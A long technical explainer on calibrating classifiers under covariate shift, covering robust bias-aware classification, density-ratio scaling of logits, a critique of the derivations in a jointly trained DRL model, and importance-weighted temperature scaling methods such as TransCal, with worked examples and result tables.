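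The 2017 kernel paper illustrates the effect with two overlapping bell-shaped distributions in two dimensions. With only the coordinates as features, the classifier's average entropy on the target was 0.93 and its log loss was 0.74. When Liu and colleagues added squares, cubes and products of the coordinates, these fell to 0.73 and 0.53. The extra features helped by limiting the choices available to the adversary, since the true boundary between the categories was a straight line and the classifier could draw it from the coordinates alone.

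Kernels extend this to very many features with little extra computation. Liu and colleagues show that the best logits are R(x) times a weighted sum of similarities between x and the source examples, so training only has to find the weights. They tested this on three UCI datasets with artificial shifts, on Abalone (trained on infant shellfish and tested on adults), and on pairs of MNIST digits with noise added to the target data. The table gives the average target loss in bits, with the loss of uniform predictions for comparison.

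| Dataset | Uniform | RBA | Kernel RBA | Logistic regression | Importance-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 2.00 | 1.94 | 1.92 | 8.15 | 4.94 |
| Segment | 2.81 | 2.55 | 2.53 | 4.37 | 4.01 |
| Sat | 2.81 | 2.57 | 2.44 | 13.27 | 8.95 |
| Abalone | 1.58 | 1.59 | 1.58 | 8.73 | 2.09 |
| MNIST, 7 or 9 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| MNIST, 3 or 8 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

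Kernels helped RBA a little on most datasets and clearly on the digits. On Abalone, RBA did no better than uniform predictions with or without kernels. Kernels greatly increased the loss of ordinary logistic regression on some datasets, from 13 to 205 bits on Sat, because a more flexible model can extrapolate more wildly.

With enough features, the scaling by R stops mattering. Suppose the example had one feature that marks A and another that marks B. The source data would determine the positive share at A and at B separately. The fitted logit at B would be four times the true log-odds, and multiplying it by 0.25 would give the true value. In the first row of the earlier table, this would reduce the loss from 0.667 to 0.13. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if the kernel is flexible enough, the ratio is accurate and both densities are positive everywhere, the classifier approaches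 the best possible target loss and error rate as the source sample grows. The scaling is therefore a way to handle limited evidence. It could fail to keep predictions cautious where a flexible model fits noise in a few source examples, because the model can learn logits large enough to offset a small R.

### The known ratio

The game treats both input densities as known. Liu and Ziebart (2014) call estimating them a separate problem, and in their experiments they limit the ratios to reduce the effect of bad estimates.

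Training with an estimate r(x) in place of R(x) still solves a game, but one whose target density is proportional to p_s(x)/r(x). Without regularisation, a constant factor in the estimate does no harm, because the fitted parameters compensate for it. An error that varies from input to input lowers the classifier's confidence on the wrong inputs. The extreme case is r(x) = 1 everywhere, which reduces RBA to ordinary logistic regression. In the example, this classifier's average entropy of 0.61 no longer bounds its true loss on the target, which can be anything from 0.42 to 1.06.

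Even when the density ratio is exact, the game does not account for the number of source examples near an input, except through any slack the user allows in the averages.

### Near-uniform predictions in high dimensions

With many coordinates, even the exact ratio can make the RBA classifier useless. In the earlier example of 160 slightly shifted coordinates, the median ratio over target inputs is exp(−20), or about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so with a logit gap of 2 nearly all predictions are practically uniform. Liu and Ziebart acknowledge in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) that their earlier method can be too conservative in this way.

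Their remedy is a third input distribution, the generalisation distribution, with density p_gen. The adversary must now reproduce the feature averages under p_gen, which one estimates by giving each source example a weight of p_gen(x)/p_s(x). In the derivation, p_gen(x) takes the place of p_s(x), so the factor on the logits becomes

p_gen(x) / p_t(x).

If p_gen is the source density, all weights are 1 and the factor is R(x), which gives the original RBA classifier. If p_gen is the target density, the weights are w(x) and the factor is 1, which gives importance-weighted logistic regression. Importance weighting is thus the same game with the strongest possible restriction on the adversary, and Liu and Ziebart call it the most aggressive member of the family.

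For the bell curves, N(0.5,1) lies halfway between the two. The factor it gives is proportional to √R(x), one of the alternatives to R(x) mentioned at the start. With a fixed logit gap of 2, the confidences are:

| x | Source as p_gen | Halfway | Target as p_gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.88 |

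Widening p_gen toward the target makes the fit less stable, because some source examples get much larger weights. An example at x = 3 gets a weight of 1 in the first case, 4 in the second and 12 in the third. Under covariate shift, with unlimited data and a source that covers p_gen, all three sets of restrictions would be true, so the choice between them depends mainly on how much sampling error the user can accept. In a two-dimensional simulation with 5% wrong labels, Liu and Ziebart widened p_gen in steps from the source to the target. The test loss improved at first but got worse at the last step, where the noisy labels had too much influence.

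Choosing p_gen for hundreds of coordinates is hard, so the 2017 paper also proposes choosing it by groups of features, called views. For features that depend only on one view, such as the French text of a document, the factor becomes the density ratio of that view alone. If the French text has the same distribution in source and target, this ratio is 1 and those features keep their full influence.

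Liu and Ziebart tested this on documents in six categories and several languages. One classifier, for example, trained on English and French versions and was tested on German and French ones. Across four such combinations, the original RBA classifier scored between 2.38 and 2.54 bits, hardly better than the 2.58 of uniform predictions. Using views lowered this to between 1.69 and 1.96. Logistic regression and importance weighting scored between 6 and 13.

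Results on four UCI datasets were less consistent. With views, the average loss on Spam was 0.85, compared with 0.97 for importance weighting and 1.80 for the original RBA classifier. Spam has two categories, so 1.80 is much worse than a uniform guess. At least one premise must have failed there. Each run had only 100 source examples, so the estimated ratio, the estimated averages, or both could plausibly have been inaccurate.

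### The log loss

The exponential form comes from the log loss, and another loss would give another formula. If the predictor pays 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, a game with two categories has a simple solution. The predictor should choose the category with the higher logit with probability

½ + ½·R(x)·(logit gap),

up to a maximum of 1. For a gap of 2, this is 0.58 at R = 0.08, 0.72 at R = 0.22, and 1 for every R above 0.5. The result changes more abruptly than with the log loss, as Liu and Ziebart also found in their 2017 simulations. On four UCI datasets, this classifier's accuracy was the best or statistically tied for best. On Vertebral, for instance, it reached 82.3%, compared with 80.5% for the same method without the ratio and 74.8% for a support vector machine, a standard classifier.

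The predictor uses these probabilities to randomise its guesses, so they are not confidences. Someone who needs trustworthy probabilities has good reason to keep the log loss, because its expected value is lowest when the predictor reports the true ones. But the log loss for a confident mistake has no upper limit, so the adversary can cause larger losses and the solution is more cautious. That caution may be excessive if only the number of errors matters.

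### Worst-case labels and worst-case inputs

The term "distributionally robust" more often refers to a different kind of adversary. In many methods, the adversary may choose any distribution within a small distance of the source, or move each input slightly. Training then makes the classifier's output change little around each example, so a photograph of a truck should still get the label "truck" after someone adds faint noise to it. This does nothing to make the classifier less confident in regions without training data.

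The RBA adversary chooses labels for the target inputs but cannot alter the inputs themselves. The resulting classifier is less confident where source data are scarce relative to target data, but it has no special protection against an attacker who alters an image. Liu and Ziebart distinguish their game from earlier worst-case methods for covariate shift, which treat the target distribution as unknown and guard against the worst one, whereas RBA assumes that unlabelled inputs reveal it.

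*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026) combines worst-case inputs with worst-case labels. Its adversary can move each target input by up to ε₁ in a network's feature space. It can also vary the label probabilities separately, which makes the method relevant to the last premise.

### When label probabilities shift

The game uses a single function g(k|x) for both source and target, which is the covariate shift assumption. If half of the B inputs are positive in the source but none are in the target, the RBA classifier's loss in the example is 0.69 instead of 0.667. The increase is small because the classifier was already unsure about B. If the labels at A change instead, from 75% positive to none, the loss rises to 0.83, even though A makes up only a fifth of the target. Label changes can increase the loss most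 where R is large, because the classifier relies most on the source labels there.

Several recent methods drop this assumption and restrict the adversary in another way. The closest to the 2014 game is that of Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*. They have labelled data from several sources, such as different hospitals, and unlabelled inputs from the target. The adversary keeps the target inputs fixed and sets the label probabilities to a mixture of those in the sources,

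g(k|x) = γ_1·P_1(k|x) + … + γ_L·P_L(k|x),

with weights γ that are the same for every input. If two hospitals' records imply a 90% and a 50% chance of a disease for the same kind of patient, the adversary can choose any value in between. The predictor is an ordinary softmax trained to minimise the worst-case log loss. In a simulation with two sources, Guo and colleagues obtained a lower worst-case loss than both a method that mixes the sources' whole distributions and a model trained on the pooled data.

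This approach is cautious where the sources disagree. Where the hospitals agree, the adversary cannot choose different label probabilities, even if hardly any of the hospitals has seen such a patient. The RBA adversary is least constrained for those rarely seen patients. The multi-source guarantee also covers the true target only if the target's label probabilities are a mixture of the sources' label probabilities.

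Kim and colleagues apply the idea to a single source by drawing ten random subsamples, each a fifth of the source's size, and fitting a separate classifier to each. The adversary chooses mixture weights within a distance ε₂ of equal weights. In their ICLR submission, the method raised accuracy from 48.4% to 87.3% on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background misleadingly predicts the type of bird. On coloured digits with a similarly misleading cue, accuracy rose from 0.9% to only 7.5%. They chose ε₁ and ε₂ using ten labelled target examples per category, so the results depend on some target labels. They reported accuracy but not calibration.

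*Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kepplinger and Vidyashankar, 2026) instead requires the worst-case distribution to stay close to both the source and a second distribution, which combines the target's inputs with the source's label probabilities. Under covariate shift, this second distribution would equal the target, but the method assumes only that the target lies within a chosen distance of both. Like covariate shift, this assumption cannot be checked with unlabelled inputs. The paper's finite-sample bounds require a bounded density ratio and apply to a simplified version of the method that ignores the loss when choosing the weights. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) similarly separates covariate shift from uncertainty about the label probabilities, and shows that the worst case always lies at one of a finite number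 of extreme points, which makes it easier to find.

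## Training the ratio estimator together with the classifier

The RBA classifier needs the density ratio before its training starts. Wang and colleagues (IJCAI 2023) removed this requirement with the joint DRL model, which trains a domain classifier alongside the category classifier and lets the category classifier's loss influence the ratio. An earlier version of their paper, *Distributionally Robust Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020), gives the derivations in more detail. Some of these derivations hold only for an exact ratio and others contain errors, which affects how we can interpret the learned ratio and the constant r.

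### Two networks and one loss

The category classifier turns an image x into a list of features φ(x), and its last layer has a list of weights θ_k for each category, so its logits are z_k = θ_k·φ(x). The domain classifier is a separate network with two outputs, τ_s(x) and τ_t(x), which are the probabilities that x came from the source or the target. Each training batch contains equally many source and target images, so the correction for sample size is 1 and the learned ratio is

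R̂(x) = τ_s(x) / τ_t(x).

Without class regularisation, which comes later, the model's predictions are the scaled softmax with R̂ in place of R:

f(k|x) = exp(R̂(x)·z_k) / Σ_j exp(R̂(x)·z_j).

Training minimises the sum of a task loss and a domain loss:

E_t[−log f(Y|x)] + { ½E_s[−log τ_s(x)] + ½E_t[−log τ_t(x)] }.

The task loss is the category classifier's log loss on the target. Computing it requires target labels, so the joint model uses only its gradients. If the density ratio is exact, the change of distribution from the 2014 derivation turns the gradients for θ_k and the features into averages over labelled source examples.

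The 2020 version contains two formulas that treat the bias, a constant added to each logit, differently. One multiplies the bias by the ratio along with the rest of the logit, and the other leaves it unscaled. Only the first fits the method. With an unscaled bias, an input with a ratio near 0 would get probabilities set by the biases instead of uniform ones, and computing the correct gradient for the biases would require knowing each category's share in the target.

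Domain-adversarial training, a common method for adapting networks to new data, also pairs a category classifier with a domain classifier, but it changes the features until the domain classifier can no longer distinguish source data from target data. The joint DRL model keeps the difference between source and target and uses it to set the category classifier's confidence.

### One mini-batch, step by step

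Suppose the categories are truck, bus and train, and a batch includes one rendering of a truck and one photograph. Both have logits of 1, 0 and −1. The domain classifier gives the rendering τ_s = 0.6 and the photograph τ_s = 0.2, so their learned ratios are 1.5 and 0.25. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The domain loss compares these outputs with the images' origins. Its gradient raises the ratio of the rendering and lowers that of the photograph.
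2. The task loss adds a second gradient for the ratio of the photograph. The photograph's scaled logits are 0.25, 0 and −0.25, which give probabilities of 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25. According to Wang and colleagues' formula, the derivative with respect to R̂ is the average logit under these probabilities, 0.42 × 1 + 0.33 × 0 − 0.25 × 1, or about 0.17. It is positive, so this gradient also lowers the ratio.
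3. An optimiser adds the two gradients and updates the domain classifier.
4. The updated domain classifier supplies the ratio for the rendering. If it is still about 1.5, the scaled logits are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, and the probabilities are 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04.
5. Subtracting the true label gives errors of −0.21, 0.18 and 0.04. A second optimiser changes each θ_k in proportion to its error and the features φ(x), and backpropagation carries the errors into the earlier layers. This update treats the ratio as a constant and does not multiply the errors by it.

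The three gradients use different data:

| Gradient | Source inputs | Source labels | Target inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain loss, for the domain classifier | yes | no | yes |
| Task loss, for the domain classifier | no | no | yes |
| Task loss, for the category classifier | yes | yes | no |

The target inputs affect the category classifier only through the ratio. In the experiments that measured calibration, Wang and colleagues updated the category classifier in every batch and the domain classifier once every five batches.

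### Why the task loss lowers the ratio

The formula in step 2 comes from the log normaliser, log Σ_j exp(R̂·z_j). Its derivative with respect to R̂ is the average logit under the model's own probabilities,

A = Σ_k f(k|x)·z_k.

If the logits add up to zero, A is 0 at R̂ = 0, where all categories are equally likely. As R̂ grows, the probabilities shift towards the categories with higher logits and A increases. A is therefore positive for every R̂ above 0 unless all logits are equal, and minimising the log normaliser always lowers the ratio.

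The logits stay roughly centred at zero if the last layer starts with small random weights, because the errors in step 5 sum to zero over the categories and plain gradient steps therefore never change the sum of the θ_k. The method depends on this centring, which arises only by accident. Adding the same constant to all logits doesn't change the ordinary or the scaled softmax, but it changes A by that constant. If the photograph's logits were −1, −2 and −3 instead of 1, 0 and −1, its probabilities would be the same, but the task loss would raise its ratio.

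This odd behaviour arises because the formula leaves out half of the gradient. For a learned ratio, the target loss is

E_t[log Σ_j exp(R̂(x)·z_j) − R̂(x)·z_Y],

where z_Y is the logit of the true label. Wang and colleagues replace the average of the second term by a constant computed from source labels. This is correct if R̂ = R, because multiplying the target density by the exact ratio gives the source density. They then differentiate with respect to the ratio as though the constant would stay the same when the ratio changes, which it would not. The full derivative at x is

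A − Σ_k P_t(k|x)·z_k,

the average logit under the model's probabilities minus the average logit under the true ones. An added constant would cancel here. The full derivative would also correct the confidence in both directions, by lowering the ratio where the model is overconfident and raising it where the model is underconfident. If the true probabilities for the photograph were 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the derivative would be 0.17 − 0.7 = −0.53, so the ratio should rise. The published formula lowers it anyway, since the missing half requires target labels.

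### Where the two losses balance

The domain loss resists this pressure. Suppose the category classifier's logits are fixed and the domain classifier is flexible enough to choose the ratio separately for each input. The derivatives of the domain loss and the task loss with respect to log R̂, per unit of target density, are then ½(R̂ − R)/(1 + R̂) and R̂·A. They cancel when

R = R̂·[1 + 2(1 + R̂)·A].

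With two categories and logits of h and −h, A is h·tanh(h·R̂), and the solutions are as follows:

| Exact ratio R | Learned ratio, logits ±1 | Learned ratio, logits ±5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.085 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 2.7 |

When the logits are modest, the task loss hardly changes small ratios but strongly compresses large ones. With logits of ±1, the learned ratio exceeds 10 only if the exact ratio is above 230. This compression is useful because very large ratios push the scaled softmax's top probability close to 1 in regions where source data may be scarce. The task loss therefore puts a soft upper limit on the ratio, though nobody chooses where that limit falls.

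The ceiling also depends on the logits. An input with logits of ±5 and an exact ratio of 5 gets a learned ratio of 0.36. An input with logits of ±1 and an exact ratio of 1 gets 0.45, even though the source covers it less well relative to the target. Joint training can therefore make the learned ratio rank inputs in a different order from the exact ratio.

In actual training, the logits also change. When the ratios fall, predictions on source examples become less certain, and the category classifier learns larger logits to compensate, which push the ratios down harder. Suppose source and target are identical and the correct confidence under the source labels is 90% everywhere. The exact ratio is 1, but the task loss pushes log R̂ down with a gradient of 0.88, and the domain loss can push it back up with a gradient of at most 0.5. The ratio would keep falling and the logits would keep growing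 until weight decay or the end of training stopped them. The predictions could stay the same throughout, so this wouldn't necessarily harm the classifier, but the learned ratio would no longer have a meaningful scale.

### A missing minus sign

The domain classifier has two outputs, so the gradient for the ratio has to reach both. Differentiating R̂ = τ_s/τ_t gives

1/τ_t for the source output and −τ_s/τ_t² for the target output,

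each multiplied by A. The second expression must be negative because a larger τ_t means a smaller ratio. The main text of the 2020 version has the minus sign, but the derivation in the appendix omits it.

Since the two outputs add up to 1, the correct gradient with respect to log R̂ is R̂·A. Without the minus sign it would be R̂·A·(τ_t − τ_s). With centred logits, the task loss would still lower ratios that are below 1, though more weakly, but it would raise those above 1. At τ_s = 0.9, where the learned ratio is 9, it would push the ratio up 80% as strongly as it should push it down. The soft ceiling would disappear because ratios would move away from 1. A programmer can avoid the problem by coding the log normaliser itself and letting the software differentiate it.

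### Class regularisation

Wang and colleagues also add a regularisation term inspired by label smoothing, a technique that trains a classifier towards, say, 90% instead of 100% for the labelled category. They change the predictor's loss in the game to

E_t[−Σ_k (1 + r·y_k)·g(k|x)·log f(k|x)],

where y_k is 1 for the labelled category and 0 for the others, and the regularisation strength r is a constant between 0 and 1. The predictive formula they derive from this game is

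f(k|x) ∝ exp( (R̂(x)·z_k + r·y_k) / (1 + r·y_k) ).

During training, y comes from the source example's label. The formula moves the labelled category's scaled logit towards 1 and leaves the others unchanged. With r = 1, for instance, it changes a scaled logit of 4 to 2.5 and one of 0 to 0.5.

At test time there is no label, so Wang and colleagues set every y_k to 1. The term r is then the same for all categories and cancels, which leaves

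f(k|x) ∝ exp( R̂(x)·z_k / (1 + r) ).

This is temperature scaling with a constant temperature of 1 + r, applied on top of the density ratio. Unlike in ordinary temperature scaling, the temperature is not fitted to make confidence match accuracy on held-out data.

The change during training only partly offsets the softening at test time. For example, if there are two categories, the ratio is 1 everywhere, and labels are positive 90% of the time whatever the input, an ordinary classifier learns a logit gap of 2.20, which gives a confidence of 90%. With r = 1 and centred logits, training converges to a gap of 2.45, which the test formula halves to 1.23, giving a confidence of 77%. The model is therefore underconfident even without a shift. Wang and colleagues report that the joint model tends to be underconfident, and a constant temperature above 1 could partly explain this.

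### Errors in the derivation

The derivation of the regularised formula starts with a lemma. It states that for fixed label probabilities g, the predictor's best choice is f = g, as in the original game. This is true of the ordinary log loss but not of one that weights the categories unequally. The minimum is then at the reweighted probabilities

f(k|x) = (1 + r·y_k)·g(k|x) / Σ_j (1 + r·y_j)·g(j|x).

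Suppose the adversary's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first category is the labelled one, and r = 1. The predictor's loss is 1.38 if it copies these probabilities and 1.29 if it predicts 0.67, 0.20 and 0.13 instead.

A second error concerns the multiplier that makes the probabilities at each input add up to 1. In the original derivation it was the same for all categories, so it cancelled. With class regularisation, solving for the probabilities means dividing it by 1 + r for the labelled category and by 1 for the others, so it no longer cancels. The exact solution for the predictor is

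f(k|x) ∝ exp( (R(x)·z_k + m(x)·r·y_k) / (1 + r·y_k) ),

where m(x) depends on all the logits at x. The published formula sets m(x) to 1 everywhere. With twelve categories, as in VisDA, and with r = 1 and all logits at 0, the published formula gives the labelled category a probability of 0.13, while the exact solution gives it 0.26.

It is also unclear what y should be in the game, because the predictor's loss is an average over target inputs, which have no labels. Using the all-ones vector from the start would solve this problem and make the lemma true, but it would multiply the whole loss by 1 + r, which changes neither player's best choice. The fitted logits would grow by a factor of 1 + r and cancel the temperature. The constant r therefore affects the final predictions only because training and testing use different values of y.

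When r = 0, none of these errors arise, and the scaled softmax is still the solution of the 2014 game if the ratio is exact and the features are fixed. When r is above 0, the model is a heuristic that combines this softmax with a form of label smoothing during training and a constant temperature during prediction. It may work well, but the worst-case argument doesn't explain why, and the 2014 result that average entropy equals the target loss doesn't apply to it.

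### What the learned ratio still means

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the jointly trained weights are no longer true density ratios, though they still carry some information about how source and target differ. In the 2020 version, they also advise against using the weights where true density ratios are essential.

Their own measurements support this warning. They trained four networks with ImageNet as the source and ImageNet-V2 as the target. An exact ratio would average at most 1 over the target. The learned ratios averaged about 2.07 with ResNet50, 0.69 with DenseNet121, and more than 2.5 with the older AlexNet. The target images were the same each time, so a ratio of 1.5 would be below average for ResNet50 and above average for DenseNet121. A constant factor like this need not affect the predictions, because the logits can compensate for it. But it means a learned ratio of 1 has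 no special significance, and inverting these ratios would not give valid importance weights.

The averages above 1 are also surprising, since the task loss should lower the ratios if the logits are centred. Uncentred logits, the missing minus sign or an undertrained domain classifier could have raised the ratios. The published results don't show which of these was the cause.

According to Wang and colleagues, most learned ratios lie between 0.1 and 10 because the category classifier's learning signal regularises them. The balance between the two losses supports this explanation only for the upper limit. With centred logits, the task loss lowers small ratios too, so it can't keep them above 0.1. If the exact ratio is close to 0 for every photograph, a fully trained domain classifier would estimate it as close to 0 with or without the task loss. A more likely reason for the missing small values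 is that the domain classifier was trained slowly or briefly.

Self-training, one of the main uses of the joint model, could also keep the ratios from falling too low. After each pass through the data, the target images with the most confident predictions are added to the source set, with those predictions as their labels. If these images made up a tenth of the enlarged source set and were representative of the target images, the source density would be at least a tenth of the target density everywhere, and the exact ratio could not fall below 0.1. However, the selection favours images that the model classifies confidently, so the ratio could still be lower for the others.

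The same mixing complicates a test of the covariate shift assumption. If the probability of each label given the features is the same in source and target, the joint density ratio for features and label equals the ratio for the features alone. Wang and colleagues estimated both ratios for each category and found that the difference shrank during self-training. They take this to mean that self-training makes the assumption hold better. That may be true, but moving target photographs into the source set should by itself remove some of the difference.

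### Joint training or a frozen ratio

The main alternative is to train a domain classifier, freeze it, and then use its ratios to train the category classifier. Wang and colleagues argue that ratios estimated in advance are usually suboptimal because the estimator and the category classifier have different objectives. They also say that the 2014 method suits simple distributions, such as normal ones, and requires prior knowledge of the data.

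The second argument doesn't favour joint training over a frozen domain classifier, which can also process images without a formula for their distribution. The first argument is better in principle, since the ratio that gives the best confidences need not be the exact one. Ideally, the task loss would teach the domain classifier to ignore differences in lighting and texture that don't affect accuracy. But the gradient the domain classifier receives contains only the average logit, without target labels or any measure of the model's errors, so it can't directly teach the classifier which differences matter.

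A frozen ratio is easier to check. A user can calibrate the domain classifier and test whether the ratios average about 1 over the target. If some are too large, the user can cap them or switch to a relative ratio, and either change has a known effect on every input. In the joint model, the amount of compression depends on the size of the logits and changes during training. Enabe and Provasi's constrained network from 2026 is closer to the frozen ratio in this respect, because its hard constraints keep the average importance weight at 1.

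Wang and colleagues tested the self-training version of their model on VisDA with one component removed at a time, using five random seeds. They removed class regularisation by setting r to 0, and the density ratio by fixing it at 1. They report that either component alone neither improved nor worsened performance, while the full model learned faster and performed better. The ratio therefore seems to help only in combination with class regularisation, which has the weakest derivation of any part of the model.

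These experiments compare a learned ratio with no ratio, so they do not test whether the ratio should be learned jointly. Testing this would require a third variant with the same networks and the same r, but a domain classifier trained on the domain loss alone. If this variant did as well as the full model, users could keep a ratio they can check and drop the task loss's incomplete gradient.

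## Other ways to correct confidence with a density ratio

The scaled softmax multiplies each input's logits by the density ratio at that input, R(x), so each photograph gets its own correction. Most other corrections instead weight labelled source examples by the importance weight w(x) = 1/R(x), so that renderings that resemble photographs count more. They use the weighted renderings to estimate how well confidence matches accuracy on photographs, then adjust one setting, usually a temperature, for all photographs.

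### Estimating target calibration from source labels

These methods rely on the identity behind importance weighting. Let ℓ(x, y) be any loss on a single labelled example, such as the log loss after dividing the logits by T. Under covariate shift, and if the source covers the target,

E_t[ℓ(x, y)] = E_s[w(x)·ℓ(x, y)].

The right-hand side needs labels only from the source. In the earlier example, A makes up 80% of the source and 20% of the target, so w is 0.25 at A and 4 at B. Suppose a two-category classifier is always 90% confident, but is right about 95% of the As and 70% of the Bs. On the source it is right 90% of the time, so ordinary temperature scaling changes nothing. In a held-out sample of 100 source examples, the 80 As have a total weight of 20 and the 20 Bs a total weight of 80. The weighted accuracy is therefore 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 75%, which is the accuracy on the target.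 A temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 90% to 75%.

| | A | B | Average gap on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.70 | |
| Uncorrected confidence | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Weighted temperature | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Logits multiplied by R(x) | nearly 1 | 0.63 | 0.06 |

Like any single temperature, the weighted one can bring the target ECE to zero while leaving the classifier underconfident about A and overconfident about B. Multiplying the logits by R(x) ranks A and B correctly by confidence but overcorrects both, because the size of the correction isn't fitted to the labels. (Training the RBA classifier would also change the logits.) The weighted temperature is better for getting the average confidence right, while scaling by R(x) is better for identifying which predictions to distrust.

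### Importance-weighted temperature scaling

Three papers from 2020 developed this idea for neural networks. They share the following procedure:

1. Set aside some labelled source examples.
2. Train a domain classifier on the network's features for source and target inputs.
3. Use its odds to compute w(x) for each held-out source example.
4. Choose the temperature T that minimises the weighted loss on those examples.
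5. Divide the logits of every target input by T.

In *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, Pampari and Ermon (2020) tested the procedure with exact weights. They took two categories of CIFAR-10 pictures at a time and changed only their proportions between source and target. In one test, the source had one picture of the first category for every four of the second, and the target had the reverse, so the weights were 4 for the first category and 0.25 for the second. Without correction, the target ECE of a small image network was 0.134. Ordinary temperature scaling lowered it to 0.124, and weighted temperature scaling lowered it to 0.030. A temperature fitted with target labels did only slightly better, at 0.027.

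Adding random noise to the weights could make the calibration error higher than with no correction. With few held-out examples, weighting could also do worse than ordinary temperature scaling.

Estimated weights gave much weaker results. Pampari and Ermon used Office-Home, which contains pictures of 65 kinds of object in four styles (art, clip art, product photographs and everyday photographs). Taking one style as the source and another as the target gives twelve pairs. The average ECE over the pairs was 0.103 without correction, 0.096 with ordinary temperature scaling and 0.098 with weighted temperature scaling. Weighting helped on six pairs and hurt on the other six. Temperatures fitted with target labels gave an average ECE of 0.036, so a good temperature usually existed, but fitting on the weighted source examples did not find it.

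Weighting did help Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression to the classifier's outputs, and lowered its average ECE from 0.134 to 0.088. Platt scaling has many more parameters than temperature scaling, so it can probably fit the source data more closely, which leaves more for the weights to correct. Unlike temperature scaling, it can also change the predicted category.

### Aligned features

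Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, minimise a weighted squared error and calibrate the domain classifier with its own temperature. They also show that the target calibration error is at most the weighted error plus the domain classifier's excess squared error times (1 + U)⁴, where U is the largest possible weight. If U is 10, the multiplier is 14,641, so an excess error of only 0.001 adds about 15 to the bound, although the squared error itself cannot exceed 2. The bound explains why large weights are dangerous, but it gives little information about the actual error.

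To keep the weights small, Park and colleagues align the source and target features with domain-adversarial training. They tested the parts of their method on images of handwritten digits (MNIST and USPS), house numbers (SVHN), and office objects (from Amazon and a DSLR camera). The table gives the ECE on the target, averaged over ten runs.

| Source → target | Uncorrected | Temperature | Weighted temperature | Weights and aligned features |
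|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS → MNIST | 0.424 | 0.369 | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| MNIST → USPS | 0.213 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.109 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 0.600 | 0.103 | 0.255 | 0.086 |
| DSLR → Amazon | 0.351 | 0.662 | 0.659 | 0.213 |

Weighting alone worked very well from USPS to MNIST, but it did worse than ordinary temperature scaling in the next two rows. In the last row it made almost no difference. Aligned features without weights reached 0.214 there, so the improvement came from the features.

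In the shift from MNIST to SVHN, most weights were close to zero, so the temperature depended on a few source examples. Their weights varied greatly from run to run, and the full method's ECE had a mean of 0.086 and a standard deviation of 0.056.

Pampari and Ermon also estimate weights on aligned features. As the example with |x| showed, such features can break the covariate shift assumption, so smaller weights don't guarantee a better estimate of the target error.

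### TransCal

Wang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, present TransCal, a method for calibrating networks already adapted to the target domain. They found that this adaptation raised accuracy on Office-Home but increased the calibration error. TransCal chooses the temperature using a weighted estimate of the expected calibration error (ECE) rather than the Brier score, because the Brier score mixes accuracy with calibration.

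The identity for ℓ(x, y) doesn't apply directly to the ECE, which is computed from whole bins rather than single examples. The accuracy and confidence within each bin have to be weighted before taking their difference. With few examples per bin, the result tends to be too high even if the weights are exact, because random errors in either direction make the absolute gap positive when the true gap is zero.

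TransCal stabilises the estimate in two ways. It raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, so a weight of 100 becomes 10 if λ is 0.5. All examples count equally when λ = 0, and the weights are unchanged when λ = 1. TransCal also uses control variates, which are quantities with a known average that can be used to correct some of the sampling error. For example, the exact weights should average 1 over the source. If they average 1.2 in a sample, highly weighted examples are over-represented, and TransCal adjusts its estimate to compensate. It makes a similar adjustment with the source accuracy.

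On Office-Home, with a domain-adversarial network, the average ECE was as follows:

| Correction | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| None | 0.268 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.168 |
| Method of Park and colleagues | 0.198 |
| TransCal without control variates | 0.186 |
| TransCal | 0.135 |
| Temperature fitted with target labels | 0.062 |

On VisDA, TransCal's ECE was 0.161 with one adaptation method and 0.078 with another, compared with 0.291 and 0.232 for ordinary temperature scaling, which doesn't use the target. Without its control variates, TransCal did worse than temperature scaling, so the improvement came from stabilising the weights.

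TransCal's way of choosing λ is questionable. It searches for the temperature and the power λ that together give the lowest estimated error, but the lowest estimate isn't necessarily the most accurate. If the source is N(0,1) and the target is N(3,1), changing λ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the average weight from 1 to 0.32, which lowers the estimated error even if calibration stays the same. The control variate partly offsets this effect because it is based on an average weight of 1.

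### Effective sample size

Weighted estimates are unstable because a few examples can have most of the weight. The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted examples would give about the same precision:

n_eff = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i².

In the example with A and B, the 100 weights add up to 100 and their squares add up to 325, so the effective sample size is about 31. The estimate depends mostly on the 20 Bs.

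For two bell curves of variance 1 whose means differ by d, the effective share of a large sample has a simple formula. The importance weight is w(x) = exp(d·x − d²/2). Its average over the source is 1 and the average of its square is exp(d²), so

n_eff / n ≈ 1 / exp(d²) = exp(−d²).

| Distance d | Effective share | Out of 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 7,788 |
| 1 | 37% | 3,679 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 183 |
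| 3 | 0.01% | 1 |

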